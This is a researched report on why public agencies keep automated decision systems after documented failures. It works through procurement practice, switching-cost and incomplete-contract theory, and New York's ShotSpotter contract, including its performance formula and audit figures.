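# Why public agencies keep using AI vendors after documented failures

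## How public agencies buy AI systems and what it means to withdraw one

Public agencies get most of their AI through procurement, the process by which governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. Few agencies employ people who could build such systems. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 officials in seven US cities and found that five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. US federal agencies have committed $5.6 billion to AI projects, according to *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) by the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that advises governments on purchasing. Much of what agencies buy consists of automated decision systems, meaning software, from fixed rules to machine learning, that makes or informs decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, which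 family a social worker visits or where police patrol. The company that sells or runs the system is the vendor. Auditors, judges or journalists have documented failures in some of these systems, and agencies have often kept paying for them.

New York City's police, for example, have paid ShotSpotter, now SoundThinking, since 2014 for acoustic sensors that listen for gunfire and alert officers. In June 2024 the comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, published an audit of the deal. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* states that the department's data "does not currently support renewal of the contract", which was to expire that December. The department answered that going without the system might endanger the public, and that it could not finish an evaluation in time. Eight months after the audit, SoundThinking (2025)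 announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The system was still in use a year later, when the NYPD revised its *ShotSpotter Impact & Use Policy* (2026).

### The life of a contract

When agency staff decide they need a supplier to solve a problem they cannot solve themselves, they publish a request for proposals (RFP), which describes the work and invites companies to bid. An RFP usually covers the scope of the work, the length of the contract, rights over data, legal responsibility for failures, and whether the agency may renew, according to *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), a study of 621 state contracts by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group. Agencies therefore usually address renewal before anyone knows whether the system works.

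Agencies then score the bids. In one of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees gave every bidder between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three companies for a live demonstration. IT reviewers typically checked security, ease of use and whether the product would run on the city's existing systems. They did not usually check whether its predictions were valid, because this kind of review dates from a time when buyers could assume software did what its programmers intended.

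The agency and the winner then negotiate, usually from templates drafted by lawyers on each side. Cities had to sign before they could use a system behind the vendor's paywall, so they settled the terms before seeing it work on their own residents. The award makes the contract official, and in some cities it requires a council vote. In New York, the rules of the city's purchasing regulator, the Procurement Policy Board, provide for public hearings on contracts and for registration with the comptroller. Two weeks before SoundThinking announced the renewal of its gunshot detection contract, the New York City Comptroller's office sent the contract back because the parties had tried to slip in an extra one-year extension, as the office explained in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025). Registration covers only procedure, so the office could not hold up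 the contract over the failure it had documented.

Once the system is running, the agency is supposed to monitor it. New York tightened this duty with the Procurement Policy Board's *Notice of Adoption of Rules* (2025), which requires agencies to complete evaluations of their vendors' performance on time. Monitoring may not prepare an agency to withdraw a system, however. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract management for AI technology*, a guide for public buyers, includes "Prepare for decommissioning" among the objectives of this stage, but none of the questions it lists for procurement staff, the buying department and the IT team is about switching a system off.

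The last two stages are the renewal option and expiry. A renewal option is a clause that lets the agency extend the contract for a fixed period without holding a new competition. Agencies typically use it by signing an amendment, as New York's police did in 2021, adding three years and $22 million to the gunshot contract. Renewal is also one of the few times a buyer can ask for better terms. In the 2021 renewal, the police added a performance clause, which set a measurable standard and reduced the company's fees if it missed that standard.

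If nobody renews the contract, it expires, and the agency must stop using the system or go through the purchasing process again. Renewal takes an amendment. Changing vendors means repeating the whole purchasing process, which by Fergusson's account can last months or years, and stopping altogether takes a plan for doing without the system. An official with little time will therefore find renewal easiest, regardless of what the auditors wrote.

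### Routes that skip steps

Much AI never goes through this sequence, and Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities most often acquire it by other routes. Their nineteen interviews are too few to reliably estimate the share acquired outside this sequence, but these other routes are well established.

The simplest is the cost threshold. City rules let employees spend up to a certain amount at their own discretion, often with a government purchasing card. The threshold is meant to sort purchases by risk, and it assumes that cheap things are low-risk. That works for office chairs but not for a free transcription tool that sends confidential meetings to the vendor's servers. Free offers, including public chatbots and gifts from universities, foundations and companies, fall below every threshold. Palantir, a data analytics company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic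 gift". One of the seven cities sends even donations through a central review, but in another the IT department often learns about small purchases only afterwards.

An agency can also join a contract that another government has already negotiated, which officials call piggybacking. In cooperative purchasing, a larger form of this, one lead state negotiates a master agreement with a group of vendors and other states sign on. Fergusson found that officials in at least 42 states had accepted such agreements, worth over $184 million to AI vendors. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a record of spending, because where an agreement listed no total price, the estimate assumed that every participating state bought everything on offer. In emergencies, agencies can buy without competitive bidding. During the COVID-19 pandemic, at least eight states hired the consulting firm Deloitte this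 way to process unemployment claims, for more than $410 million in total.

These purchasing shortcuts also affect how an agency withdraws a system. An employee who pays by card accepts the vendor's standard terms, and a city that piggybacks on another agency's contract often takes over that agency's terms. Neither set of terms is likely to include a performance clause that fits the buyer's own use. A small subscription may also continue without a renewal decision, so nobody has to ask whether the tool works. It is easy to drop, though, because the agency only has to stop paying.

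### What counts as a documented failure

A documented failure is a serious fault recorded by an audit, a court, a regulator, a study or well-sourced reporting. It counts even if the agency disputes the finding or the vendor met its contract. New York's police argue that a ShotSpotter alert is not necessarily a false alarm just because officers find no evidence at the scene, and they are probably right about some alerts. The comptroller's auditors concluded that ShotSpotter generally met its contractual obligations, because the performance clause covered missed gunshots but not false alarms.

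It also matters who was at fault. In the gunshot system, sensors pick up a sound and software classifies it. An employee of the vendor then listens and confirms or overrules the software, normally within a minute, before the police receive an alert and send officers. When sensors failed to register gunfire in Harlem, which the company attributed to noise and dense building, the fault lay in the technology. If the employee dismisses a real shot as a firework, the vendor's service has failed, and a better classifier would not have helped. The police department alone was at fault for not tracking how many hours officers spent on alerts that led nowhere. Records do not always separate these faults. The New York City Comptroller's figures for wrongly dismissed gunshots combine those dismissed by the software with those dismissed by a person.

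Britain's National Audit Office (2021), writing about large government digital programmes in general, warned that people often blame the technology when there is rarely a single cause. It listed causes including shifting requirements, over-optimism, poor supplier performance and a lack of capable staff. If the fault lies in how an agency uses a system, a rival product would fail there too, so the decision to keep the vendor needs little explanation. The cases that need explaining are those in which the product or the vendor's service was at fault and the agency kept both.

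### From no change to exclusion

An agency that learns of a failure has more options than keeping or scrapping the system. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What the agency does | Does the system stop? | Does the vendor lose business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Carries on under the same terms | No | No |
| Repair | Gets the vendor to fix the fault, or changes its own procedures | No | No, apart from any fee reductions |
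| Restricted use | Limits where or for which decisions staff may use it | In part | Seldom |
| Suspension | Switches it off for a time | For a time | Depends on the contract |
| Lapse | Lets the contract expire | Yes | Yes, for this system |
| Termination | Ends the contract early | Yes | Yes, for this system |
| Replacement | Buys another system for the same job | The old one does | Usually |
| Exclusion | Refuses the vendor future work | Not by itself | Yes, for new contracts |

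Withdrawal is an agency's decision to stop using a system, either by ending the contract or by letting it expire. An agency can end a contract early through termination for convenience, which does not require proof of fault, or termination for default, which requires a breach by the vendor. If the contract sets a weak performance standard and the vendor meets it, the agency will find it hard to terminate for default, even if the product serves the public badly.

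Researchers differ on what counts as withdrawing a system. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) study "abandonment", an organisation's decision to give up a system because of its actual or potential harms. They distinguish this from repair and include systems that were never finished. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) list 61 government systems that agencies had paused, cancelled or banned. Of these, 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoria, mostly on face recognition. Only 31 of the 61 had been in use, and these are the closest to withdrawals, though some were paused rather than ended.

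An agency can stop using a system without dropping its vendor, or drop the vendor without ending the system. In March 2025, New York's police also renewed a contract for case management software from a SoundThinking subsidiary, which SoundThinking (2025) valued at about $43 million over three years. That is nearly twice the value of the renewed gunshot detection contract. SoundThinking would have remained a supplier even if the department had taken down every gunshot sensor.

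Michigan's unemployment agency replaced its vendor but kept the automation. Its MiDAS system, from Fast Enterprises, wrongly flagged more than 40,000 people for fraud. According to Redden and colleagues, the agency stopped using MiDAS for automated fraud assessments in 2015, but Fergusson reports that it did not replace the system until 2022. The new system, from Deloitte, also screens claims automatically.

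Exclusion is the rarest outcome in the sources, although the Procurement Policy Board's rules let an agency declare a vendor "non-responsible" and pass it over for a contract. The rules also let the vendor appeal to the agency head and then to the mayor, and they provide a path to rehabilitation.

### Four explanations and a missing record

One reason an agency might stay with a vendor after a documented failure is switching costs, which are everything it must spend or risk to change vendors or do without one. An agency is in vendor lock-in when these costs are high enough to keep it with a vendor it would not choose if it were starting over. If lock-in is the main reason agencies stay, they would be most reluctant to drop systems that other work depends on, such as a benefits platform, and more willing to drop stand-alone tools. Officials would also complain about products they keep renewing.

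Weak performance clauses may also explain why agencies keep using a vendor after failures. If a contract leaves out the requirements that matter, the vendor can fulfill it with a flawed system, and the agency has no contractual ground to act. This explanation is more likely when an auditor finds that the system is inadequate but the vendor has met its contract, as happened in New York.

Diffuse accountability would produce a different pattern. Responsibility may be spread over so many parties that none is held responsible for a failure. The vendor blames the agency's decisions, the agency blames the vendor's software, and the harm falls on the people with wrong scores or cancelled benefits. An agency in this position would likely act only when an outsider, such as a court, holds one party responsible.

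Keeping a system despite a documented fault may also be reasonable, because it may still be better than the available alternatives. New York's police made a similar argument, and auditors found that officers reached the scene sooner after an alert than after a 911 call, though by much less than public data had suggested. But the department had not made that comparison itself. An agency that keeps a system for good reasons should be able to state them, and to change its decision if the data change.

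Several of these can be true of one contract, so it helps to ask which would have to change for the agency to leave. Answering that requires looking at cases, and the publicly known ones are a skewed sample. An agency that lets a contract lapse has little reason to announce it, whereas vendors issue press releases about renewals. Governments kept no registries, so Redden and colleagues had to find their 61 systems by asking experts and searching the press, and they do not regard the list as complete.

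Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found that 91 of 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents, or under 5%, involved a system that its owner had abandoned. The other 95% did not necessarily stay in use, since the figure counts only abandonments that someone recorded. The recorded reasons may also mislead. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 public cases. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners about projects they had dropped or thought they should have dropped. Ethical concerns came up in only 3 of those 17 cases, while development problems such as poor data or weak performance came up in 14. The survey was very small, and many of its cases came from private companies, but it fits the suspicion that organisations often abandon systems for more ordinary reasons than those newspapers report.

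Because quiet withdrawals go uncounted, agencies look more stubborn than they are. Undocumented failures are also missing from the record, which has the opposite effect because the systems involved are probably still running.

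## What theory predicts when a supplier fails

The public record of AI withdrawals is too patchy to show, on its own, why agencies stay with vendors whose systems fail, so it helps to work out first what each explanation predicts. Economists and political scientists developed most of these explanations for other things that governments buy or run, such as mainframe computers, prisons, paved roads and cable television, and the explanations apply to AI contracts with few changes.

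### Low first prices, later dependence

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of economic research, traces switching costs to investments that a buyer would have to repeat with a new seller, such as buying equipment, setting up a relationship and learning to use a product. Switching costs can also be psychological, since people tend to grow fonder of products they have already chosen.

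A simple model of switching costs has two identical sellers, one buyer and two periods. Suppose each of two AI vendors would spend $10 million to serve an agency for one contract term, and changing vendors would cost the agency $3 million. At renewal, the rival would lose money if it charged less than $10 million, so the vendor that holds the contract can charge just under $13 million. Both vendors foresee this when they first compete, so they bid the first price down to $7 million, accepting a loss to win the contract. The agency pays $20 million over the two terms, the same as if switching were free.

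So in the simplest case the early discount fully offsets the later overcharge, even if the agency never thought ahead. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that real markets usually work this well. Among other problems, a price that starts low and then rises gives buyers the wrong signals about whether to switch. They find this pattern clearest where sellers negotiate prices individually, as vendors do with agencies at renewal. In government, the official who secured the low first price may also have left the job by the time a successor pays the high one. A gift, such as the policing software New Orleans received from Palantir, makes the first price zero, whatever the giver's motive.

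The model treats quality as fixed, but the same reasoning applies to a product that fails. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, notes that buyers become dependent unless sellers specify all their future prices and qualities. If a contract fixes the price but leaves quality open, the incumbent can let the service decline at a cost to the agency of up to $3 million before the agency would do better elsewhere. That limit counts only the agency's losses, which may be much smaller than those of residents.

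Theory predicts that a buyer with high switching costs will put up with more from its seller. Economists still disagree about how switching costs affect prices, but that disagreement doesn't change this prediction. Klemperer (1995), in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, described a seller choosing between a low price that wins new customers and a high price that earns more from existing ones. Arie and Grieco, in *Who Pays for Switching Costs?*, add a short-term effect that can push prices down. The evidence on government buyers is old but fits the prediction. Greenstein's 1993 study of federal mainframe purchases found that agencies tended to buy again from the incumbent.

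For an agency with an AI system, the switching cost would include:

- moving years of records out of the old vendor's format and checking that nothing went missing;
- connecting the new system to the agency's databases, payment software or dispatch desk;
- retraining staff, who will work more slowly for a while and make more mistakes;
- running a new competition;
- the risk of a lawsuit, whether from the old vendor, a losing bidder or people whose cases go astray in the changeover;
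- going without the service during the change, or paying for two systems at once.

Replacing a chatbot subscription may take an afternoon, while replacing the platform that pays a state's unemployment benefits could cost more than the annual fee. Vendors can also raise switching costs deliberately. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors' blades would not fit. A vendor that stores case records in a format only its own software can read also makes it harder for customers to switch, whether or not it intended to.

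### Hold-up

Switching costs would do less damage if the two sides could settle everything when they sign. Oliver Williamson, an economist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize for work on this problem, argued that they cannot. In his prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he explains that people try to act rationally but have limited foresight, so all complex contracts are incomplete, meaning they leave some future events or aspects of quality unspecified.

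When something unforeseen happens, the agency and the vendor have to bargain again. The agency is now in a weaker position because it has invested in one vendor, whereas before the award it could choose among several bidders. Economists call it hold-up when the vendor uses that advantage to extract better terms. An agency might discover, for example, that its fraud detection system flags people who share an address with a suspect. If the contract does not cover this, the vendor can demand a high price for changing the system because no competitor can bid for the job.

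Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, list four kinds of investment that create such dependence, and each has a counterpart in AI contracts. The first is equipment built for one customer, such as a custom link between the vendor's software and a county's case files. The second is investment tied to a location, such as acoustic sensors mounted across a city. The third is skills that are useful only with one partner, such as caseworkers' knowledge of one vendor's scores and screens. The fourth is capacity that a supplier builds for one large buyer, such as analysts hired to serve a single big city. This fourth kind can shift the advantage to the agency, because the vendor has a lot to lose if the city leaves. A large agency may therefore be able to demand repairs at renewal, and New York's police got a performance clause that way in 2021.

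Shorter contracts only partly solve the problem. They reduce the time an agency is bound by bad terms, but as Crocker and Masten point out, they also force it to negotiate the next deal sooner, when neither side can easily replace the other.

In 1968 Harold Demsetz proposed that, where only one company could sensibly serve a market, governments could auction the right to serve it and rely on competition for that right instead of regulation. Williamson (1976) replied in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* with a study of cable television in Oakland, California. The winning company had offered a very low price, then fell behind schedule and asked for easier terms, which the city granted instead of replacing the company. Other cases went better. London Underground later contracted out its electricity network for thirty years without running into Oakland's problems, although the contract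 took considerable resources to write and monitor.

### Quality that nobody can write down

Hold-up concerns what a vendor can demand from an agency, but an incomplete contract can also lead a vendor to neglect quality while meeting all its obligations. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) modelled this in *The Proper Scope of Government*, with private prisons in mind. In their model, a contractor can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality. The contract is too vague for either to breach it, and the government can see the quality but cannot prove it to a court.

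A private contractor keeps all the money it saves by cutting costs and bears none of the resulting loss of quality, so it cuts too much. If e is the effort spent on cutting costs, c(e) the saving and b(e) the loss of quality, the best stopping point for society is where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, so that another dollar of effort saves one dollar after subtracting the lost quality. The contractor instead continues until c′(e) = 1, because it ignores the lost quality.

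A vendor also improves quality too little, because it gets paid for an improvement only if the government agrees to buy it, and the two sides split the improvement's value evenly. Suppose a vendor could develop a fix for wrongful fraud flags for $600,000, and the fix is worth $1 million. The vendor expects to collect $500,000, which is less than the fix would cost, so it doesn't develop it, and the $400,000 net gain is lost.

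New York's gunshot contract shows how this could work for AI. A vendor that is held responsible for missed gunshots but not for false alarms has a financial reason to send alerts when in doubt. Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves, but acknowledge that this may not be true of, say, leaving prison guards untrained. It may not be true of AI either, since skipping a check on the data behind a benefits system saves the vendor a few weeks of work and could cost thousands of people their income.

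Hart and colleagues mostly leave out competition between contractors. They say in a footnote that if one of many similar contractors does badly, "the government can always switch to another". But an agency's ability to switch is the point in dispute when it is deciding whether to keep a failing vendor.

One of their own cases also suggests that better contracts would not be enough. ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, by bidding well below a competitor, partly because it assumed lower wages. The contract specified the types of workers ESMOR should hire but still let it take on guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. ESMOR also breached the contract by giving guards less training than it required. The immigration service did not do what it could to enforce the contract, and in June 1995 the detainees rioted and the guards ran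 away. Weak terms explain why ESMOR could hire warehouse guards, but not why the agency tolerated a breach it could have acted on. ESMOR also lobbied politicians and gave them money, so political influence may be part of the answer.

Changing a contract after signing is expensive even if nobody behaves badly. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, compare two ways of paying a contractor. Under a fixed price, the contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it has reason to cut costs, but each change needs a new negotiation. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses costs and adds a fee, so changes are easy but the contractor has little reason to economise. They conclude that cost-plus contracts suit complex projects better, because no buyer can plan for everything that will come up.

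Governments, however, tend to use competitive bidding, which goes with fixed prices. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, found that public bodies in Northern California awarded 97% of their building projects this way, while private owners used open bidding for 18% of theirs and negotiated 44%. When a fixed-price building project needs changes, the buyer tends to suspect bad workmanship and the contractor bad planning. An agency and an AI vendor could similarly argue over whether a false positive (an alert or accusation where there was nothing to find) came from the model or from the agency's data.

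These disputes are costly enough that bidders plan for them. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimated that adapting highway paving contracts cost between 7.5% and 14% of the winning bid. Paving is far simpler to specify than software that predicts child neglect, so the share may well be higher for AI, though nobody appears to have measured it. Public contracts are also harder to adapt than private ones. *Political contestability and public contract rigidity* (2019) compared contracts for one standard product and found that terms were more rigid when the buyer was a public body, and even more rigid when political risks were prominent. The study attributes much of this to officials protecting themselves against opponents and outside critics. An official who expects a controversy over an AI system may therefore write a contract that makes the system harder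 to repair.

### When switching pays

A simple rule puts these costs together. Switching pays the agency when

T × [(p − q) + a(H − h)] > S

T is the number of years the agency expects to use the new system. The annual fees for the old and new systems are p and q, and H and h are the annual harm, in dollars, that the two systems do to the public. The agency bears only a share, a, of that harm, through compensation, legal bills, staff time and lost reputation. S is the switching cost. The rule leaves out money already spent on the old system because the agency cannot recover it whatever it decides.

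Suppose the old and new systems have equal fees, the old one does $10 million of harm a year, the new one would do $4 million, and the agency bears a tenth of the harm. Switching costs $8 million, and the agency looks five years ahead. Over that time, switching would prevent $30 million of harm but save the agency only $3 million. That is less than the cost of switching, so the agency keeps the old system.

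The agency would switch only if it bore more than about 27% of the harm (8 divided by 30). Below that share, the incumbent could charge more than its rival and still keep the contract. In this example, it could raise its price by up to $1 million a year before the agency would want to leave.

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Agency's gain | Public's gain | Switching cost | What the agency does | What would be best |
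|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3m | $30m | $8m | Stays | Switch |
| Agency bears 30% of the harm | $9m | $30m | $8m | Switches | Switch |
| Switching costs only $2m | $3m | $30m | $2m | Switches | Switch |
| Agency looks only three years ahead | $1.8m | $18m | $8m | Stays | Switch |
| New system does $9m of harm a year | $0.5m | $5m | $8m | Stays | Stay |

In the last row, the rival product is only slightly better. Switching would save the public $5 million and cost $8 million, so staying is right for everyone, even though the old system does $10 million of harm a year. An auditor who documents H has therefore not given the agency enough information to decide. The agency also needs to know h, the harm the new system would do, and it usually has to guess because it has never run that system. If every product of that kind shares the fault, the agency should raise its estimate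 of h after an audit of the old system.

The rule also covers an agency that stops using AI for the task. In that case, q is the cost of doing the work by hand and h is the resulting harm, including the loss of any good the system was doing. S may be lower, since the agency does not need to buy or install anything.

### Why the agency's share of the harm is small

The agency pays nearly all of the switching cost, so the size of *a* matters a great deal. One reason *a* is small is that many people contribute to a failure. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, arguing that so many officials take part in a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He still wanted officials judged individually by what they did and knew, and rejected blaming either whoever sits at the top or the organisation as a whole.

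In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to software. She discussed the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of faulty code, missing safety hardware and poor handling of early reports. Besides many hands, she named three obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. An AI contract adds more hands, including whoever supplied the training data, the purchasing staff who scored the bids and the caseworker who accepted the system's score. When responsibility spreads this way, the shares do not have to add up to the whole. For example, the agency may bear a tenth of the responsibility for a harm and the vendor a twentieth.

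Officials can also act deliberately to limit blame. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The tactics he listed included passing the buck and throwing good money after bad. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood sorted such tactics into managing how a failure looks, handing the risky task to somebody else, and adopting procedures that leave officials little to be blamed for. Hiring a vendor to supply a risk score combines the last two, since the vendor made the score and the official followed the procedure.

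Blame avoidance also affects how an agency compares the old system with a new one. If a gunshot detection system sends officers on pointless trips, the harm is routine and its causes are obscure. If the police switch it off and someone bleeds to death in a street the system used to cover, it will be clear who switched it off. The agency may therefore bear a larger share of the harm from the new system. In the starting case, suppose it still bears 10% of the harm from the old system but would bear 30% of the harm from the new one. Switching would raise the harm it feels from $1 million a year to $1.2 million. It would stay even if switching were free, so better data formats and shorter contracts would not help.

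The same motive can also lead an agency to leave its vendor. If a newspaper investigation makes the old system notorious, the agency suddenly bears more of the harm the system causes, and leaving becomes the safer choice, even if the agency already knew everything the newspaper found.

### Escalation of commitment

The decision rule leaves out money already spent, but people often take it into account. The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), where 240 business students played executives at a fictional company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive research money, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then read how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the choice themselves and seen it go badly gave that division the most, about $13 million on average,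 compared with less than $10 million in each of the other groups. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. Staw explained it as self-justification, since investing more let the students keep believing they had been right.

In *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), Frederick Fox and Staw found that participants committed more to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and their superiors had resisted the policy from the start. An official who got an AI system approved despite a sceptical council is in much the same position.

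Experiments in which students spend an hour dividing imaginary money are weak evidence about officials who spend years on a contract. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks for nine years. Banks whose senior managers had left were more likely to write off bad loans afterwards. This fits escalation theory, because new managers have no need to defend their predecessors' loans. However, banks do not replace managers at random, and some may have hired new ones specifically to deal with bad loans.

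### Telling the explanations apart

One of these theories could explain almost any contract an agency keeps after the fact. Williamson acknowledged this problem in his own field, where transaction costs (the costs of making and enforcing deals) had earned a "well deserved bad name" because people could use them to explain anything. A theory is useful here only if it predicts something the others do not. The table gives one such prediction for each theory, along with evidence that would count against it.

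| Explanation | What it alone would lead one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs | Agencies drop failing systems when they are replacing the surrounding software anyway | Agencies keep cheap stand-alone tools as long as they keep core platforms |
| Hold-up | The vendor's prices for changes and data exports jump after the award | Vendors repair unforeseen faults free of charge, even for agencies that cannot leave |
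| Incomplete contracts | Vendors fix the faults their contracts measure and neglect the rest | Agencies ignore clear breaches, as the immigration service did with ESMOR |
| Many hands | Agencies act when a court or a statute makes one party pay | Agencies stay even after the whole cost falls on them |
| Blame avoidance | Withdrawals follow publicity, including publicity that reveals nothing new | Agencies act on obscure audits as often as on front-page stories |
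| Escalation of commitment | Officials who bought a system defend it, and their successors drop it | New leadership makes no difference |
| Staying is reasonable | The agency compared the alternatives before it renewed | The agency renewed without looking at any |

Many hands and blame avoidance will be the hardest pair to tell apart, because a lawsuit brings both costs and publicity, but the timing of an agency's exit can help. An agency avoiding blame should drop the vendor when the story breaks, which may be years before a judge rules, while one that bore too little of the cost should wait until it has to pay. Escalation is easier to check because public records usually show who signed a contract and who was in charge when it ended.

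## What the contracts measure and who they hold liable

If agencies keep failing systems because their contracts are incomplete, vendors should repair the faults that their contracts measure and neglect the rest. New York's gunshot detection contract is a good test of this because the auditors, the vendor and a group of public defenders have all published figures on it.

### A score that false alarms can raise

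Since March 2022, SoundThinking has had to meet a 90% target in each of New York's five boroughs. It must detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers, leaving out silenced weapons and the smallest calibres, and place each shot within 25 metres. The audit by the New York City Comptroller gives the formula:

score = published ÷ (published + missed + false negatives)

Published incidents are the alerts the company sends to the police. Missed incidents are shootings the sensors did not register, and false negatives are shootings the software or the company's reviewer dismissed as some other noise. The company supplies the number of published incidents, and the police supply the other two numbers.

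Every alert the company sends therefore counts as a success, whether or not anybody fired a gun. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, so it scored 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. It could have reached 90% in two ways.

| Manhattan, February 2022 | Alerts sent | Shootings missed or dismissed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 105 | 30 | 78% |
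| The company catches 17 of the 30 lost shootings | 122 | 13 | 90% |
| The company sends 165 more false alerts | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| The company sends 200 more false alerts | 305 | 30 | 91% |

The contract gives the company a reason to send an alert when in doubt. If the sound was gunfire, the company avoids a false negative. If it was a firework, the alert adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of a fraction smaller than one, which raises it slightly.

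There is no evidence that SoundThinking games the formula on purpose. Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defenders' organisation that wants the city to drop the system, obtained the police department's own log of 75,266 alerts from March 2015 to August 2024. Officers confirmed 16.57% of them as gunfire, and the organisation found that the rate stayed low throughout. The low rate predates the target by seven years, so the target did not cause it, but it gave the company no reason to fix it.

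The formula probably also makes the company's score too high by undercounting missed shootings. The police can report a miss only if they learn of the shooting some other way, usually through a 911 call or a patrol. In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) cited a police estimate that 75% to 80% of shootings are never reported to 911, and offered this as the main reason to buy the product. If that is right, many of the shootings that the sensors miss never enter the formula. If the police had learned of only a quarter of the shootings missed in Manhattan that February, the true number of misses would be 100 instead of 25, and the score would be 50%. That score is likely too low, since people are more likely to report a shooting that injures somebody, but nobody can calculate the right figure from the data the contract uses.

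### What a missed target costs the vendor

When a borough scores below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the company owes the police a service credit, a reduction in its fee, of two weeks' fees for that borough. For Manhattan, where the annual fee is $602,504, the credit is $23,173, or about 4% of the annual fee. If every borough failed in every quarter, the company would lose about $1.13 million a year, or 15% of its fees.

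In practice SoundThinking has lost far less. Its published monthly scores show boroughs below 90% in 18 of 135 results between April 2022 and June 2024. Those 18 failures led to four credits, three for Manhattan and one for Staten Island, worth $90,756 in total. That was roughly half of one percent of the company's fees over the same nine quarters, which came to about $16.5 million.

The two-month rule accounts for much of the gap. In July 2022 four of the five boroughs missed the target, and Staten Island scored 81%. Only Manhattan's results led to a credit, because it missed the target again in September. In 2024 Manhattan scored 85% in March and 83% in May, but the two months fell in different quarters, so the company owed nothing.

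The police can deduct the credit from the next year's invoice or spend it on expanding the system. They receive it as a refund only if they decide not to renew. If an agency renews, the vendor's penalty for poor service is therefore a small discount on further service.

Still, the clause may have done some good. Manhattan had fallen short of 90% in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022. The company moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, and in 2023 the borough fell short in only two months. The theory of incomplete contracts predicts this pattern. The evidence is thin, though, because the company may have moved the sensors for other reasons, and sending more alerts would also have raised the score.

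### What officers found when they arrived

In June 2023 every borough met its target. The New York City Comptroller's auditors traced the outcomes of the 940 alerts that police responded to that month.

| Result at the scene | Alerts | Share | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | not given |
| Unconfirmed, no evidence either way | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes |

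Officers spent 426.9 hours on the 818 alerts that they could not confirm. That equals about 36 twelve-hour shifts if one officer went each time, and twice as many if two did. The police replied that officers already on patrol handle these calls, so the alerts do not create overtime, but those officers could have been doing other work.

The police had reasons for objecting that an unconfirmed alert is not always false. Officers may find no casings if the shooter used a revolver, which keeps them, or fired from inside a car. Most alerts come in the evening or at night, when officers cannot easily get footage from private cameras. Detectives may find evidence days later, but the police log records only what the first officers found.

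SoundThinking made the same argument and published recordings of five New York alerts that officers had not confirmed. It said even an untrained listener could tell the sounds were gunshots.

The objection is sound but limited. When the New York City Comptroller said in February 2025 that false positives had sent officers out "nearly 87 percent of the time", he treated every unconfirmed alert as false. The audit showed only that between 5% and 87% of alerts were false. The log that Brooklyn Defender Services obtained suggests that the true figure is well above 5%. Around the Fourth of July, alerts more than triple and the share that officers confirm drops, as one would expect if the system often mistakes fireworks for gunfire.

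Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so the police might never have heard of them without the sensors. At the fees listed for the five boroughs, the sensors cost about $18,500 for each of these 33 shootings, not counting officers' time. Whether this is a good price depends on how many of the 33 had victims or led to arrests, which the audit does not report.

A better performance clause would be hard but possible to write. The auditors asked the police to develop a standard that took unconfirmed alerts into account. The police answered that they were open to one but that the auditors had not proposed any. A target for confirmed shootings would also be flawed, because it would depend on how hard officers searched, which the company cannot control, and would push reviewers to hold back doubtful alerts, some of them real. But if a recording can prove that an unconfirmed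 alert was gunfire, as the company argues, then independent listeners could judge a random sample of alerts each quarter, and the contract could penalise false alarms as well as missed shots. The renewed contract does contain performance criteria and penalties, as SoundThinking has pointed out, but the dispute is about what they measure.

### What 215 state contracts contain

New York at least had a number to dispute. To find out what is typical, Kim and Kesari (2026) sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, which has led many cooperative purchasing agreements, for *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists.

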